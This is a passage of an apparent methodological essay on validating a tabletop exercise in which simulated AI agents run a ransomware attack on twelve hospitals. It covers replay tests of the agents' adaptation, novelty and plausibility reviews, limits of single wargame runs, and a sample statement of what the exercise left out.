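The check on breadth uses the control cell's list of shared resources. At the intended speed, the region would have had about six incidents by 12:30 and its three teams would have closed three, so some hospitals should have waited for help. With only 36 moves, it would have had about four incidents and hardly any queue. The slow agents would therefore have made this check fail too, and the same repair would fix both. If the agents kept to their speed but nobody waited, someone in the control cell probably invented a spare team for a hospital that sounded desperate. To prevent that, one person should hold the list and approve every use of the resources on it.

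The reviewers should also check how the exercise portrays hospitals just outside the region. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* compares two emergency departments before and during an attack on four nearby hospitals. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled. These figures cover the whole attack period, so they don't provide a rate for a single afternoon. But if the neighbouring hospitals in the exercise accept every diverted ambulance without difficulty, the control cell should add an inject in which one of them refuses.

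During lunch, the control cell checks whether the agents adapt by replaying the attack with one different action. At 12:20 the duty manager has every hospital change its staff passwords but leaves the supplier connected. Twelve minutes later, the agents should start creating new accounts. If they make the same moves as before, they are following a script, and the control cell has to add the missing rule. If an agent instead creates new accounts before its old passwords have failed, the control cell should delay the reaction until the agent could have detected the change.

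A different move in the replay is evidence of adaptation only if an unchanged replay gives the same moves as the original. The spreadsheet passes this test because its random numbers are fixed, but people and language models may not. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), AI referees ruled twice on 378 actions from nine games, with the dice rolls held fixed. Referees who could only adjust a rulebook's difficulty score changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes on the second run, while those who set the difficulty themselves changed 14 to 16%. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers referees, not adversaries. But if the two outsiders or a language model chose the agents' moves, the control cell would need several unchanged replays for comparison.

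A replay also can't show how the rest of the day would have gone, because the duty manager would have responded to the new moves. Epstein kept the players' actions fixed for this reason. The reviewers should therefore judge only the agents' next few moves.

### Checking novelty and plausibility

At nine o'clock, each player wrote down ten expected events and gave the list to the reviewers in a sealed envelope. After the exercise, the reviewers pick the day's ten main events and count how many of them were predicted by most players. A prediction must say what will happen and to whom, because a vague one such as "communication problems" would fit any crisis. Epstein similarly wrote down four research hypotheses before seeing any results. One proved right, one failed, one could be tested only in part and one could not be tested at all.

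This exercise would probably fail the novelty check. Most hospital managers would expect locked files, a ransom demand and a threat to publish records, and they might well foresee eight of the ten events. The planner can accept that here, because the aim was to test speed. To make a later exercise more novel, the planner could replace the gang with the agent that merges patient records and will not stop. Surprising the players is not enough to show that an event is novel, since they may fail to foresee something any specialist would have expected. A list of expected events from someone who has investigated real attacks helps to distinguish novel events from those that were only unfamiliar to the players.

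To check plausibility, the reviewers ask three people who did not write the scenario: someone who has built or tested AI agents, someone who repairs hospital networks after attacks, and an ambulance controller. Each reads the log without being told how the day ended and marks every move as possible, impossible or unknown. They should judge whether a move could happen, not whether it is likely, or they will reject everything unfamiliar. Roger Meade makes this distinction in his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, arguing that a game's assumptions need only be possible, not realistic or even plausible.

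Suppose the network specialist objects that nobody can create an account through the supplier's connection without a code from an engineer's phone. The password replay depended on creating such an account, so the control cell has to correct the rule and repeat the replay. The midday result stands because the agents never tried to create one there. If the exercise's results matched a real attack, that would be encouraging but would not settle every such question. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* points out that a game can match a real outcome even if some of its simplifying assumptions were wrong.

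### What one run can establish

One run can reveal a gap in a plan. If the duty manager disconnects the supplier and then finds that no order specifies who may reconnect it, the gap is real whether or not the attack was typical. A successful run is much weaker evidence that the plan works, because a different attack or a different duty manager might have led to a different result. According to Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game*, the wargame designer Phillip Pournelle said that a single game predicts "a" future, not "the" future. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, which draws lessons from Millennium Challenge 2002, advises against ever claiming that one wargame has validated anything, though a series may discredit a bad idea.

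In the collection by Downes-Martin and colleagues, John Hanley defends the use of single games. He argues that players learn about more than the events that occur, because they consider many courses of action before choosing one. He gives the example of a US Navy study group that played out an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in February 1990. The game revealed shortages of transport and precision weapons that the real deployment ran into later that year. But Hanley chose successful games to make his case, so they do not show how often a single game misleads.

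Repeating the exercise helps, but runs can agree because of how the exercise was designed. Peter Perla warns in the same collection that when games keep producing the same result, analysts still have to find out whether the real world would produce it for the same reasons. In the fictional region, disconnecting the supplier will end the attack in every run because the designer gave the gang no other way in, so more runs would not show whether it would end a real attack.

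Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion. One finding from his games rested on 15 of the 378 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. Another rested on 190, and only one of the four repeat runs changed it, in a single game. The hospitals' main conclusion, that duty managers should have authority to disconnect the supplier, rests largely on one assumption about the gang.

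The planner can test that assumption. If the gang has a second way into three hospitals, disconnection cuts new incidents from twelve an hour to three, which the response teams can handle. If it has a second way into nine, incidents continue at nine an hour and the backlog keeps growing. The order is enough on its own only if the gang has a second way into fewer than about six hospitals. The region's IT staff can investigate how likely that is.

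The report should cover every run and replay, even those that embarrass the organisers. At Millennium Challenge 2002, the control cell promised the opposing force that the analysis would mention the earlier runs, but according to War on the Rocks, it did not.

### The statement of what was left out

All exercises change something for safety or convenience, and the effect on the results may be unclear. In naval air-defence exercises, the defending ships all stay in action throughout a raid, and aircraft playing anti-ship missiles keep above a fixed height. According to CIMSEC's *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, nobody knows exactly how such artificial conditions affect the share of missiles that the defenders appear to hit. Every exercise report should therefore list what the organisers left out or slowed down, and say which side each change helped if they know. For the twelve hospitals,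 assuming there was no time to repeat the half hour in which the agents moved too slowly, it might read:

*This was a one-day tabletop exercise, and nobody touched a real system. The gang's agents took ten minutes per cycle instead of the planned six, so the duty manager faced a slower attack and hospitals hardly had to compete for help. The six-minute figure was itself a guess. The gang had only one way in, which made disconnecting the supplier look more effective than it may be. The agents could not read email or imitate a manager's voice, and the players knew that an attack would start at noon. Both conditions helped the players. The organisers assumed that engineers would need ten minutes to disconnect the supplier, and do not know whether this is too long or too short. The jump to 18:00 left out most of the afternoon, and nobody played the second or third day, when staff would be tired.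 The players had foreseen eight of the ten main events, so their performance is not evidence that they could handle an unfamiliar threat.*
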